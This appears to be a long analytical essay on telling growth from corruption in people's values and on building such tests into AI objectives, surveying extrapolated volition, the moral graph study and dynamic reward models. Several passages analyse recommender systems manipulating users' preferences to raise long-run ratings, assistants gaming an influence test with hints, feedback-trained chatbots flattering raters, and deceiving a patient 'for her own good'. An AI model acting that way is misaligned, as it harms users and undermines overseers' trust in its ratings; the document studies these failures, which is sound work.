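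This suggests also testing whether people go on adapting a new value to their own experience. A friend introduced Nguyen to jazz, and he thinks she would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he had valued exactly what she did in it. A cult might instead be disappointed if a member's values differed at all from its own. People can also recover from capture. 99% Invisible's *The Score*, about Nguyen's latest book, recounts how he became so bored with his own writing that he nearly left philosophy, then stopped pursuing the profession's metrics and followed his curiosity.

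An assistant couldn't reliably detect capture by asking people about their values, because the values they act on can change while the values they state stay the same. Nguyen describes academics who still sincerely say they care about truth and wisdom, but who judge each article by how often others cite it.

### Hard cases

**Children's upbringing.** Small children don't direct the process that gives them their first values, and they can't leave it. Some choices can't wait until they are able to decide. For example, deaf children who get cochlear implants, which give them a form of hearing, ideally get them before the age of three. The choice affects which community they grow up in and what they come to care about. Nearly all parenting would fail a strict procedural test. A more reasonable test would be whether the upbringing leaves children increasingly able to question what they have learned.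 Parents who punish every doubt would still fail. But applying this test requires judging how much independence is good for a child, so it is no longer neutral about values.

A person who takes an antidepressant may find that she cares about her friends and her work again. The drug acts on her brain without giving her any reasons, as the cult's drugs did with Elsa. But she chose it, knew roughly what it was for, and can stop taking it with her doctor's help. It seems a change can bypass someone's reasoning and still be legitimate if she has authorised it. However, if the drug unexpectedly makes her reckless, she didn't choose the recklessness by consenting to the treatment.

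Parents can't fully foresee how a child will change them, and they can't undo the change. Most people would still count their new devotion as growth. Perhaps a change like this counts as growth if the person knew the step was irreversible when they took it. But a cult could also ask its recruits to take a lifelong vow, so the test would have to depend on whether people had accurate information and were free from pressure when they made the commitment.

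In a thought experiment that AI safety researchers often use, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% more like a murderer. He could do a lot of good with the money, so he accepts. Murder now troubles him slightly less, so the next offer looks better. He chooses each pill freely and could stop after any of them, but each makes him less likely to want to stop. So an observer should check whether the process weakens a person's motive to stop, as well as whether anyone is preventing them from stopping. Gandhi could protect himself by signing a binding agreement before the first pill, as Diane did when she arranged for a friend to watch for signs of mania. But the agreement would then bind a later self who objected to it.

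The procedural test can detect corruption that nobody caused. Phineas Gage had no control over how the iron rod that went through his head changed him, so the test flags the change. The test fails when the person was in control. A landlord might read widely, argue with friends who disagree, and conclude after years of honest thought that poor people don't matter. If nobody deceived or pressured him and he remained willing to reconsider, the test counts his contempt as growth. A defender could insist that good reasoning would never lead him to that view, but this uses the conclusion to judge the process.

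### How psychiatry treats causes

Psychiatrists usually diagnose by symptoms. Since 1980, the DSM has mostly left causes out of its criteria, partly because psychiatrists of different schools couldn't agree on them. But a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder requires a traumatic event, and the DSM's general definition of mental disorder excludes expectable responses, such as grief after a death.

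That exclusion uses a person's history to show that an alarming state is normal, whereas the procedural test more often uses it to raise suspicion about a state that looks harmless, such as Elsa's love of jazz.

The different approaches make sense because clinicians and developers have different tasks. A clinician has to help a patient who is already in a certain state, and may be able to do so without knowing what caused it, as a surgeon can set a broken leg without knowing how it broke. A developer decides what a system will be allowed to do to people and partly controls the process by which it affects them, so a standard for processes is directly useful.

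The test is less useful for deciding what to do afterwards. If someone secretly gave Elsa a drug that removed her love of jazz, that change would fail the test for the same reason as the cult's did. So the test gives grounds for objecting to what the cult did, but not for anyone else to reverse it. A friend or an assistant could tell her what the cult had done, help her meet people outside it, and leave her to decide what she thinks of the music.

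### What a system would have to record

To apply the test to its own influence, a recommender system or assistant would need a log of at least four things:

- what it showed or told the user, in what order, and which alternatives it passed over;
- what it was optimising for, and over what period;
- who first raised a subject, and what the user had said about how they hoped to change;
- when the user tried to change direction, and what the system did next.

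Most of this concerns the system's own behaviour, which its developer can store exactly. The period matters because a system that picks whatever the user is most likely to click on next may change people's tastes by accident, whereas a system that maximises clicks over a year can gain by changing them. The last item can show whether users really have control. If Finley presses "show me less of this" on jazz videos ten times and their share falls only from 40% to 38%, Finley was able to object but the objections had little effect.

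The person's side is much harder to observe. Three hours of jazz videos a night could come from growing curiosity or from a compulsion that Finley hates. Many influences on Finley, such as a friend's enthusiasm or a lonely month, would leave no trace in the log. Even a perfect record of what the system did wouldn't show how much of the change the system caused. To estimate that, researchers would have to compare similar users that the system treated differently. Any limit on measured influence would depend on such estimates.

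Systems could also game the test. If developers rewarded an assistant for changes that users appeared to start themselves, it could learn to drop hints until users asked for what it would otherwise have suggested. This is still easier to detect than manufactured approval, because the hints would be in the log. But someone outside the company would need access to the log, and a detailed record of how people's religion, politics or sexuality had changed could be used against them. In 1965, the police in many American states could have used such a record to prosecute gay men. It would therefore be safer to keep full details of the system's behaviour and as little as possible of what users say.

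### The six cases

| Case | Did the person direct the change? | Could they stop or redirect it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | Yes | Yes | Growth |
| Elsa | Hardly, after the first meetings | No | Corruption |
| Medicated gambler | No | Only if he knew the cause | Corruption |
| Woman with anorexia | Often at first | Less and less | Unclear, probably corruption |
| Gay man in 1965 | Yes | Yes | Growth |
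| Bob | Only in part | In principle | Partly illegitimate |

The procedural test distinguishes Elsa's case from Daniel's, which the tests of harm and endorsement couldn't do. It also works for the gambler, though nobody manipulated him. He hadn't agreed to a craving to gamble when he agreed to treatment for Parkinson's disease, and unless a doctor had warned him, he had little chance of connecting the two.

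The woman with anorexia may have begun with a diet she chose herself. Each step, like each of Gandhi's pills, can weaken the wish to turn back. But whether she passes the test depends on her history. E, who admired thinness for years before she fell ill, and who built her life around being thin, might pass.

The gay man reached his new attitude by reflecting on his own life, despite strong social pressure. The test also casts doubt on his earlier wish to be straight, which that pressure had probably helped to produce. But if he had changed his mind after talking to gay activists, a hostile psychiatrist could still have used the test against him by claiming that they had recruited him through manipulation. An observer would have to judge the activists and the psychiatrist by the same standard, asking whether either had lied to him, threatened him or made it hard for him to leave.

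Bob didn't set out to become a conspiracy theorist, and like Finley, he could have closed the app. But he has lost more of his ability to change course than Finley has, because a love of jazz doesn't stop anyone from listening to other music, whereas conspiracy theories often lead people to distrust the journalists, scientists and relatives who might correct them. If the videos also deceived him, he was choosing based on false information. The procedural test therefore gives a reason to object to what the recommender system did, even though Bob is healthy and content. As with the harm test, the verdict depends partly on whether his theories are true.

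## What the person would value under better conditions

Bob wants his beliefs to be true. If his conspiracy theories are false, and he would drop them after seeing good evidence, then in one sense his new outlook already conflicts with his own values, even while he defends it. This suggests another test. A change is growth if it moves someone towards what they would value with more knowledge, thought and time, and corruption if it moves them away. AI researchers call predicting those values extrapolation. Carroll and colleagues call an AI objective a "privileged reward" if it gives one set of evaluations this kind of authority.

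This standard is attractive because it still comes from the person's own mind, but doesn't require an observer to accept whatever they say today. However, someone has to decide what "better conditions" are.

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the best-known version of the idea. In his opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would do what he asked but wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred would ask for if he knew better. He proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on the volition of all humankind, wherever people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough.

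The proposal has several clauses, and each requires a decision that somebody must make before the extrapolation can start.

| Clause | Example | What someone must decide first |
|---|---|---|
| We "knew more" | Fred learns where the diamond is | Which claims are true, and how he comes to learn them |
| We "thought faster" | With another week's thought, someone finds an easier way to reach a banana | Which habits of thought get the extra time, since an obsession could use it too |
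| We "were more the people we wished we were" | Fred loses a hatred he disapproves of | Which of his wishes about himself to trust |
| We "had grown up farther together" | Fred matures by living and arguing with others | Which company and influences help people mature |
| "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Fred's own wishes decide which of his desires count | Whether a bad process has shaped those wishes |

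These decisions, including the choice of starting state, require some view of what damages a person's values. Yudkowsky worries that extrapolating a six-month-old baby in isolation might produce a kind of super-infant, because nothing in the baby's mind aims at becoming an adult. He raises the same question about people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease. He suggests that humanity might define a range of acceptable starting minds and require any mind outside it to grow into that range first. But setting the limits of that range is much like deciding what separates disorder from difference.

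The choice of experiences is just as hard. Yudkowsky describes the ideal as giving someone new knowledge, letting them think for a year, and seeing what they believe after fifty more years of growing up. Fred could spend those fifty years at a university, in a monastery or in Elsa's cult. Yudkowsky doesn't want to model people as if they lived in isolation, but he would let the system leave out some social influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk television. The natural reason to leave them out is that they would make people worse, which is a judgement about corruption.

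Someone also has to decide how far to extrapolate a person's values. Yudkowsky measures this by "distance" from the present person. At a short distance, the person would readily agree with the result once someone explained it. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. Suppose our distant future selves have an 80% chance of placing enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow. Yudkowsky thinks this might be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with them. A distant extrapolation could then justify preventing a change more easily than imposing one. This limits the damage from a mistaken extrapolation, although a mistaken prohibition could still block growth.

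The last clause in the table would let people decide for themselves how a system should extrapolate them, but this may not solve the problem, because Bob might ask it to leave out everything he could learn from mainstream journalists. Yudkowsky accepts that the process needs a satisfactory starting definition, and that different definitions could lead to different stable results, each best by its own standard. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, acknowledges that even "know more" seems value-laden. It also notes that giving people more self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others.

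Nobody can check a prediction about what someone would think after fifty years of growth. Bob's recommender system could predict that he will be grateful after another year of conspiracy videos, show him the videos, and turn out to be right. For dealings between people, Yudkowsky recommends extrapolating a friend's wishes only as far as the friend would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement is decisive. A chat assistant can follow the same rule by telling a user the missing fact and seeing whether he changes his mind.

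Yudkowsky doesn't think this rule is enough for a very powerful system. If a genie warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, and Fred orders it to stop arguing and obey, Yudkowsky doubts that granting the wish would help Fred. The woman with anorexia is a similar case, because she may have heard every argument about starvation and still refuse food.

### One patient, three starting points

Imagine a 25-year-old woman who has had anorexia since she was 19. Before that, she cared most about her friends and playing the violin. She now values thinness above her life, and her doctors want to know whether she still would under better conditions.

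If we start from her present self, more knowledge may change little, because many patients already know that starvation can kill them. More time to think might give her better arguments for her position. If she wishes she had more self-control, becoming more the person she wishes to be might mean eating even less. But if part of her wants help, as is true of many patients, a little more reflection might strengthen that part. Two careful extrapolations from the same woman could therefore give opposite answers.

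If we start from her self at 18, we can predict a different 25-year-old only by leaving the illness out of the experience that counts. At 18, she would probably have been horrified to learn that she would one day rank thinness above music and her life, but she did so after seven more years of experience. If she resembled E, who had admired thin women since adolescence, even leaving out the illness might not remove the value.

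Consulting the woman's predicted recovered self gives the clearest rejection of thinness, partly because we selected that self for having recovered. Suppose a system predicts 100 possible futures for her at 35. In 60 she has recovered and regrets what she valued, in 25 she is still ill and defends it, and in 15 she has died. All of the recovered selves reject her present value, but only 60 of the 85 living selves do, or about 71%. Nobody knows how to count the 15 futures in which she died, and preventing those deaths is the main reason for treating her.

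Relying on the recovered self would support feeding her against her will, while relying on an unconflicted present self would support respecting her refusal. The recovered self may well be the right choice, but the extrapolation didn't establish that, because we had already decided that recovery would be an improvement.

### Removing the effects of disorder first

A natural proposal is to remove the effects of the disorder and then extrapolate the person's values from what is left. We do something similar when we wait for a drunk friend to sober up before taking his resignation letter seriously. Whether this correction is neutral depends on what we remove.

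If starvation has made it hard for the woman to concentrate, restoring her concentration doesn't assume that thinness is bad to value. We can describe the problem, and test whether it has gone, without mentioning what she values. Likewise, predicting what the medicated gambler would want on a different drug doesn't assume that gambling is bad to value. These corrections still assume that clear thinking is better than confusion, but almost everyone accepts that, including most people with unusual values.

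Removing the value she places on thinness is different. If we delete it before asking what she would value, we should expect the answer to leave it out. The deletion isn't neutral even if the disorder caused the value. Deleting values because of what caused them would also remove the cancer survivor's new devotion to her children, and perhaps Jean Améry's resentment.

Yudkowsky offers a more careful reason for removing part of someone's mind. In another of his examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and claims his reason is that Steve hurts people. A system that could read Fred's mind would find that his real reason is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

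This correction relies on Fred's own standards. It would also apply to a patient who wishes she could stop thinking about her weight, but not to E, who has no such wish. It would not automatically protect the gay man in 1965, because while he still wished to be straight, his own standards would have supported removing his attraction to men. An observer who thinks that prejudice produced the wish has to correct the wish first, but a psychiatrist of the time would have corrected the attraction.

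### The moral graph

Researchers can ask people which changes in values they recognise as learning, instead of predicting where reflection would lead. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) did this in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* with 500 Americans, recruited to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. They object that coherent extrapolated volition treats people as black boxes, and they wanted a record of values that anyone could inspect.

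Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. One was from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose 10-year-old son wouldn't do his homework, and one from someone who wanted to know what weapons the January 6 rioters had used. The language model GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider when answering. If a participant began with a slogan, GPT-4 asked about choices they had made in their own life and what they had paid attention to.

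GPT-4 used the interview to write a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to when choosing. The list left out merely practical considerations. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might check that it is open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the quiet reflects something they value for its own sake. Participants could edit their cards, and 97% of participants ended up with one.

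Klingefjord and colleagues then compared values. They call one value wiser than another in a given context if people who learn to choose by it no longer need the other one there. The new value may clarify what mattered about the old one, or balance it with something else that matters. They distinguish this from a shift in focus, in which a person decides that a different good is important. In the parenting case, participants agreed that moving from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity was a gain in wisdom, because both aim at a sense of achievement. Moving from igniting curiosity to fostering a healthy family environment would only have been a shift in focus.

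To collect these judgements, the researchers had GPT-4 write stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that context, and these arrows form a network called the moral graph.

They ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages by the links between them. A value gains rank when arrows lead to it, and gains more when those arrows come from highly ranked values. If some people judge A wiser than B and others judge D wiser than A, the support for A also raises D's rank, even if nobody compared D with B.

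The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle in which the arrows led back to where they started. The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 89.1% of participants felt it represented them well. About 4% of the time, the researchers found no value that could settle a conflict and left it open.

The researchers also tested whether relevant experience would count for more as more people took part. In 60 conversations, participants said they had had or considered an abortion, and the value they expressed most often was "informed autonomy". Its PageRank position rose to the top as the researchers added more participants' judgements, while its position by direct votes slipped slightly. This result is encouraging, but it concerns only one value in one of the three cases.

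### Does agreeing on wisdom avoid the bias?

People tend to see someone's true self in changes they approve of, so they might also see wisdom in those changes. The definition of "wiser" gives some protection against this bias. It requires the new value to preserve what mattered about the old one, so a rater who follows it can't simply vote for the value they like better.

But the definition also fits some terrible changes. E could say that she had always loved tennis because it let her master her own body, and that anorexia showed her a purer way to do it. Bob could say that he had always valued the truth and now understood that this meant distrusting official sources. A good writer could make either change sound like learning, and the trial's stories came from a model instructed to make each change plausible as a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases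 could affect the results, and that more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people.

As with judgements of the true self, researchers could check for this by reversing the stories. Suppose 70% of raters say that a parent became wiser by moving from discipline to curiosity, while 60% of a separate group say the same about a parent who moved the other way. Either change would have received an arrow if researchers had tested it alone, because a majority endorsed each one. Together, the results would suggest that raters were mostly responding to how the stories were told.

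One participant's interview shows another way approval can enter. She began by saying that abortion was murder, and the interviewer turned her views into a card called "religious adherence". She accepted the card only for conversations with fellow Christians, because encouraging people of other religions in their faith would violate her own. The highest-ranked value in that part of the graph was "faith-anchored personal growth", which emphasises a person's own relationship with their faith and their conscience. Many people would call that wiser, but a believer who puts obedience to scripture first could call it a shift in focus from God to the self.

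Klingefjord and colleagues reply that participants largely accepted the outcome, but they describe the evidence in two ways. In one place, they report that 89% of participants agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position. In another, they report that 89% of those with a less wise value endorsed the wiser one ahead of their own. These are different findings, because a participant can consider the outcome fair and still prefer their own value.

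If researchers had run the study in 1965, most participants would probably have said that a gay man became wiser by giving up men and starting a family with a woman. PageRank couldn't have recovered the opposite judgement, because it ranks values using only the arrows that a majority has approved. The graph's advantage over a hidden extrapolation is that critics can find the arrow they object to and ask for the judgement behind it.

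### Is there a single answer to find?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised a deeper objection in his 2021 essay *On the limits of idealized values*. The many ways to idealise a person may lead to different values. Suppose one version of a woman reflects alone for a century and another reflects among friends, and each ends up thinking the other is mistaken. Carlsmith doubts that any fact makes one of them the authority. She could use her present attitudes to choose between them, but idealising was supposed to improve those attitudes. At some point she may just have to decide which version to trust.

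A defender of extrapolation can reply that the versions won't disagree about everything. Almost any version of Fred wants the box with the diamond in it, and almost any version of the gambler would want to know about the side effects of his medicine. Where the versions diverge, Yudkowsky himself advises leaving options open. This reply works, but it means the test is least useful for the deepest changes in values, which are the ones people most need a test for.

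An idealised self could also give bad advice. A comment on the Arbital page discusses the philosopher David Sobel's objection that a perfected self might find the ordinary person's life so inferior that it would recommend death. The comment proposes giving the idealised self only knowledge and skills that the person could gain with enough time and resources. Such a self would then regard the person as misinformed rather than hopeless.

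Consent can settle some of these choices. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guidance that users have authorised from goals that others define or enforce for them. Diane authorised guidance through her agreement with her psychiatrist, and a user could similarly ask an assistant to hold him to his long-term aims. E would never give that permission for her anorexia.

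Other critics object to the idea that people share a goal for an AI system to discover. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, think coherent extrapolated volition wrongly treats moral disagreement as the result of misunderstanding, too little thought, or impulses that our best selves would reject. In their view, people can disagree about fundamental values and still live together because they have norms, courts and legislatures to manage conflict. They would rather build AI systems that behave appropriately in each setting.

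This is partly unfair to Yudkowsky, who thought it unlikely that everyone would arrive at one grand moral theory. On the Arbital account, a system should prevent disasters that nearly everyone would want to avoid and leave alone matters on which people differ, such as pizza toppings. Still, the proposal depends on how much agreement would remain after extrapolation. One contributor to the forum discussion *CEV* argues that agreement gets harder the further people are extrapolated, so they would look for common ground first and extrapolate from that.

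Appropriateness can't replace extrapolation as a test of growth. Leibo and colleagues concede that people once considered slavery appropriate. In 1965, norms might have kept the peace between a gay man and his neighbours by requiring him to hide his sexuality. Leibo and colleagues' theory is more useful for deciding how people who disagree about his life should treat one another.

### A fixed floor

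Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, would hold AI systems to a fixed minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness, whatever people want or would want. Competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, is the objective, and the other three limit how a system may pursue it. Above this minimum, the system can adapt to different cultures and to reasonable disagreements about values.

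Kazeev and Phan anticipate the complaint that this floor is a product of Western culture. They accept that their defence of it belongs to a tradition, but argue that each part can be checked against something other than popular approval. Researchers can compare factual claims with reality, a system's stated confidence with its internal probabilities, its advice with the outcome, and how officials apply rules with how predictable those rules are supposed to be. They add that extrapolation already relies on part of the floor, because working out what people would want if they "knew more" requires a standard of accuracy.

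The floor is most useful here as a ban on deceiving people for their own good. An assistant might predict that the woman with anorexia will recover if it lies to her about her weight, and that her recovered self will be grateful. Extrapolation could justify that lie. Kazeev and Phan would forbid it even if idealised humanity endorsed it, though the assistant could still choose its emphasis and timing as an honest doctor would. The ban protects users from a system that is wrong about what they would want, and from one that accepts the prediction because it is convenient.

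But the floor governs the system's conduct and doesn't determine which of a person's values are healthy. Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine what counts as competent help, and treat a contested goal as a legitimate value trade-off. If the woman wants to lose weight and her doctors want to keep her alive, we can't choose between those goals on competence alone.

Lawfulness is also unclear as a standard. Kazeev and Phan mean predictable and impartial rules, not obedience to every statute, and they mainly want to stop systems from helping with acts such as bribery and fabricating evidence. An assistant in 1965 would have needed another moral standard to decide whether helping a gay man avoid prosecution fell below the floor. Accuracy would have helped him only if the assistant had given more weight to evidence such as Evelyn Hooker's study than to the opinion of most psychiatrists.

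### The six cases

Daniel passes at a short distance. He suspected that he would love jazz if he understood it better, and he was right.

Elsa might pass the test too, which is a mistake if the test is meant to assess how she changed. With a few weeks of attentive listening before she encountered the cult, she might have come to love jazz just as Daniel did. In that case, the cult used drugs and coercion to move her towards what she would have valued under better conditions. We can use extrapolation to condemn the cult's methods if she would have rejected them on learning about them, but this doesn't show that anything is wrong with her love of jazz.

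The medicated gambler doesn't know what his drug can do. If he learns this and still prefers to gamble, an observer would need to predict what he would want without the drug and explain why that prediction should count for more than his current preference.

Whether the change in the woman with anorexia counts as corruption depends on which self the extrapolation starts from, because her recovered self would call it corruption and her present self might not.

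The gay man's self-acceptance probably counts as growth if "knew more" means knowing what was true. A man who learned of Hooker's findings would have had less reason to wish he were straight. But someone in 1965 would have had to extrapolate his values, and most psychiatrists would have included their own theories in what he "knew".

Bob fails this test if his theories are false and better information would change his mind, so we can use it to condemn his new outlook by a standard he shares. This works only if the extrapolation includes the evidence in a form he can still take seriously. If it includes another fifty years with the same recommender system, he may become even more certain of his theories.

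## Writing the tests into an AI system's objective

Developers train many AI systems to maximise a number, such as clicks, ratings or approval. To use a test for value change in training, a developer would have to build the test into that number or into a limit on how the system may raise the number. A clinician can leave part of a definition to judgement, but training doesn't reward a system for anything its objective leaves out.

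### A model in which people change

Most alignment methods represent what a person wants with one fixed reward function, a rule that gives every action a score. Carroll and colleagues use a family of reward functions instead. Their model, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, has five parts:

- the possible states of the outside world;
- the person's possible states of mind, which include preferences, beliefs and moods;
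- the actions the system can take;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person's mind after each action;
- a reward function for each state of mind.

Each reward function can also score actions the system takes while the person is in another state of mind. Bob's current reward function can therefore give a low score to a future in which he enjoys watching conspiracy videos.

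These scores are whatever the best available learning method would infer from the person's feedback at the time, not the person's true values, so they may reflect tiredness or a false belief. Carroll and colleagues doubt that developers could do much better. To recover someone's true reward function, if there is one, developers would need either an accurate model of every human bias or feedback from a person in ideal conditions.

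In the model, a situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's situation is ambiguous because in his natural state he wants the system never to show him conspiracy material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, but as a conspiracy theorist he wants it always to show him the material, even if he stops being one.

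A policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the states of mind they pass through, compared with a system that does nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person. Influence in this sense includes side effects as well as deliberate persuasion, and it isn't necessarily bad, since a good maths teacher also influences pupils.

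### When it pays to change Bob

In his natural state, Bob rates a step with conspiracy material at −100 and one without it at +10. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates a step with the material at +100 and one without it at −100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the best policy depends on how many steps it plans for.

| Steps | Always show the material | Always do nothing | Better policy |
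|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 | Do nothing |
| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 10 + 10 = 20 | Do nothing |
| 3 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | Show the material |

Over H steps, showing the material yields 100H − 200 and doing nothing yields 10H, so changing Bob scores higher when H is at least 3. A stronger objection from Bob would only raise that minimum. If he rated the first step at −1,000, changing him would still score higher once H reached 13.

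Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple settings in which a person can change in one way and can't change back. If the average rating after the change is higher in the long run than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change, because the initial loss is fixed while the gain keeps growing.

A system that planned only one or two steps ahead would leave Bob alone, but it would have other faults. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, and a system that looks one step ahead doesn't account for that loss. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a recommender picks each video by predicting how long the user will keep watching in that session, and its developers repeatedly retrain it on the results. With accurate enough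 predictions, it will end up with the same policy as a system that explicitly plans the whole session.

### Eight objectives

Changing the planning horizon doesn't remove the problem, so a designer has to decide whose evaluations count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight options.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What it rewards | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | High ratings at the time | Turns people into those who give higher ratings |
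| Final reward | The person's at the end | Approval in retrospect | Ignores everything earlier selves objected to |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Whatever they first wanted | Can lock in old values, or make a later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person's as it would have developed without the system | What that person would rate highly | Gives up on helping people develop better than they otherwise would |
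| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step | High ratings, provided the person changes exactly as they would have anyway | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now | The best next step | Allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One chosen evaluation | Whatever that evaluation favours | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Improvements that none of them objects to | Often permits only inaction |

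Final reward is close to the endorsement test because both rely on the person's approval at the end. It is even easier to game than real-time reward. The system needs only one step. If it shows Bob the material, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates that step at +100. If it does nothing, he rates the step at only +10. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles this objective, since people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

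Like the procedural test, the natural shifts reward disregards approval that the system itself produced. But it doesn't test whether the person's course without the system would have been good. If Bob's friends would have drawn him into conspiracy theories anyway, the system would come to serve those theories.

Privileged reward could represent an idealised self, as in coherent extrapolated volition, or a moral standard. None of the other objectives accounts for dysfunction or for harm the person doesn't mind. They use only the ratings of the person's various selves, and a rating doesn't show whether something in the person has failed.

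The example of Derek, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows how serving someone's initial values can go wrong. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He doesn't pursue it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he did become a poet, he would hate it and rate each step of that life at −10.

A system that maximises initial reward will make Derek a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he becomes. The system ignores changes in his values but still causes them, because living the life he wants changes what he wants. Maximising natural shifts reward leads to the same mistake, because Derek would have remained ambitious without the system. Under final reward, the best policy is to keep him writing until the last step and then stop encouraging him, so that his ambition returns in time for him to approve of it all.

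Real-time reward handles Derek's case well, but it can override a person whose selves all agree. In another example, a person now rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After being influenced, they would rate inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both selves prefer inaction. Over two steps, though, doing nothing yields 5 + 5 = 10, while influencing the person and then doing nothing yields 0 + 25 = 25. The system therefore influences the person against the wishes of both selves, because the second self rates everything higher. Adding the ratings assumes that a point means the same to both selves, which is hard to justify.

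### A veto for every self

ParetoUD avoids such comparisons. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among these policies, the system chooses one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another.

This works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each future Taylor would prefer their own career, but both would agree that either career is better than remaining stuck. The system may therefore encourage either one.

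Richard Pettigrew proposed a similar rule for nudges, which are small changes in the presentation of a choice that steer people towards one option. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had suggested that a nudge is legitimate if people think afterwards that it made them better off. Pettigrew objected that a nudge could manipulate people into thinking so, so his rule requires them to agree both before and after the nudge. Unambiguous desirability extends this rule to long series of actions.

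The drawback is that each self has a veto. For Bob, the only permitted policy is to do nothing, which seems right. But the woman with anorexia could veto any policy that helped her value thinness less, and the gay man's earlier self could veto help in accepting himself. Even selves that never come into existence have a veto, provided the system could have produced them. A more persuasive system could produce more of these selves, so it would face more vetoes and probably have to do nothing in more cases.

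Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always satisfies this standard, so ParetoUD would often recommend it. Their objection is slightly too strong, since inaction fails it in Taylor's case, where both careers are better than inaction for everyone. But Taylor's case is unusual, because most disagreements between a person's earlier and later values are about whether the change was an improvement.

### Two stories with the same numbers

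The most important result in the paper by Carroll and colleagues concerns Diana, the tired user whose AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. A nudge energises her, and without one she becomes tired again.

Tired Diana's ratings match those of Bob in his natural state, and energised Diana's match those of Bob as a conspiracy theorist. The number of states, the available actions and the effects of each action are also the same. If Bob is right in his natural state and Diana is right when she is energised, the system should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. But a rule that uses only the structure of the situation must treat them alike, so it will be wrong about one of them.

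Except for privileged reward, the objectives in the table treat Bob and Diana alike. If Bob starts in his natural state and Diana starts tired, real-time reward (over three or more steps) and final reward favour influencing both, which helps Diana but corrupts Bob. Initial reward, natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward, myopic reward and ParetoUD favour leaving both alone, which protects Bob but denies Diana a change she would welcome. Privileged reward can give the expected answer for both, but only if someone has already decided to trust the natural Bob and the energised Diana.

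One objection is that the numbers must be wrong. If becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad for Bob, he should rate it low enough in his natural state to outweigh every later gain. Carroll and colleagues answer that this would be strategic voting. The conspiracy theorist could respond by raising his own ratings, and the two could keep adjusting their ratings against each other forever.

A better objection is that the description is incomplete. If it recorded that the videos were false, and that Diana had signed up for the trainer because she wanted to exercise more, the two cases would no longer be identical and a rule could separate them. Carroll and colleagues accept this but doubt that developers could record everything relevant in practice, especially for a system that influences people's hobbies, travel plans and politics at once.

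Even with better records, someone would have to decide that false videos and Diana's earlier wishes matter, and that the time of day and the colour of the couch don't. People who think that only the later self's approval counts would leave out both the videos and the earlier wishes. Choosing what to record therefore requires a view about what separates growth from corruption. The model can't supply that view, but it can help a developer apply it consistently and find out what a system would do with it.

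This argument uses simplified examples in which the ratings are known. In practice, developers would also have to learn how people's ratings change. Carroll and colleagues suggest collecting feedback from many people, on the assumption that two people in the same state of mind would give the same ratings and respond to the system in the same way. If that assumption failed, even a system with the right objective could predict someone's reaction badly.

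### Limiting how far a system may move someone

Kanwal and Tran treat influence as natural and unavoidable, so they limit it instead of trying to eliminate it. Their system tries to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate. The model tracks the person's beliefs separately from their four layers of preferences. It also separates what the system does from how designers arranged the interaction, such as the layout of a feed. Five conditions restrict which policies the system may use.

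The condition they call bounded influence compares two paths. One is how the person's preferences would be expected to develop under the system's policy, and the other is how they would develop under a baseline policy. At each step t, the influence is the distance between the two:

influence(t) = distance(expected preferences under the policy, expected preferences under the baseline)

The total influence over all steps must not exceed a budget, B, and the influence at any single step must stay below a cap. Kanwal and Tran intend the budget to limit the total change and the cap to limit its speed.

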